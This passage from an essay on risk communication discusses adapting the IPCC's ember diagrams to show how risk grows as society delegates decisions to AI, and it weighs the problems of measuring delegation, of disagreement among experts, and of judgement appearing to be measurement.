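The diagram would be much harder to draw for a whole society, because there is no agreed global measure of delegation. If a firm hands over 90 of its 100 kinds of task, but these take up only 30% of its working hours, its level of delegation could be 90% or 30%. Temperature has a milder version of this problem, since researchers can measure both sea surface and global temperatures but may disagree about the ratio between their rates of warming. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate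 Change*, explain that the IPCC converts warming of the sea surface into global warming by multiplying it by 1.44, whereas observations from the 20th century suggest about 1.25.

AI experts would also be less comparable than climate experts. Suppose six of them place the transition to high risk at 40%, 45%, 50%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The median is 65%, which none of them chose. Climate experts who disagree can consult a large shared literature, such as the more than 300 articles reviewed for the IPCC's 2019 diagrams on land. Computer scientists, doctors and labour economists share much less literature. Some AI experts also work for companies that sell the technology.

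Nobody has tested the link between delegation and harm at high levels of delegation. Climate scientists have physical models and evidence from earlier warm periods, but no past society has delegated 80% of its important decisions to machines. The colours in the upper part of the diagram would therefore be guesses. Drills in a single profession could test the lower part, which is a reason to begin there.

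### Judgement that looks like measurement

Smooth colours on a numbered axis can make expert judgement look like measurement, and critics have raised this objection to the IPCC's own diagrams. During work on the 2007 report, some argued that the diagram involved too much expert judgement. The chapter updated the assessment in its text but did not include an updated diagram. That appeared in a journal two years later.

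The criticism has some merit. Marbaix and colleagues, who collected the IPCC's ember diagrams in a database, found that the reasons for some transitions between risk levels may be impossible to recover without records of the experts' discussions. Analysts who average the columns add more false precision, because they score the levels from 0 to 3, which treats a high risk as exactly twice a moderate one. Marbaix and colleagues accept that any such choice is partly arbitrary. The scale also stops at "very high", although risks keep growing beyond that point, as the IPCC notes under a diagram for Australasia.

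Without the diagram, however, governments would still have to decide how much warming to accept, and they would have to weigh thousands of pages of evidence themselves or trust someone's summary. With a documented procedure, outsiders can at least see who judged the risks and by what criteria. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans went further for coastal risks. Its experts scored nine factors, such as erosion and the density of buildings, subtracted points for protective measures and converted the totals into colours. The scores are still judgements, but a critic can dispute one of them and work out how the colour would change.

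The objection is stronger for delegation to AI, because the colours are based on far fewer measurements. A diagram could partly answer it by printing each expert's estimate beside the column and leaving a level blank where no study or drill supports a judgement. In the dispatch example, most of the column for staff influence would be blank.
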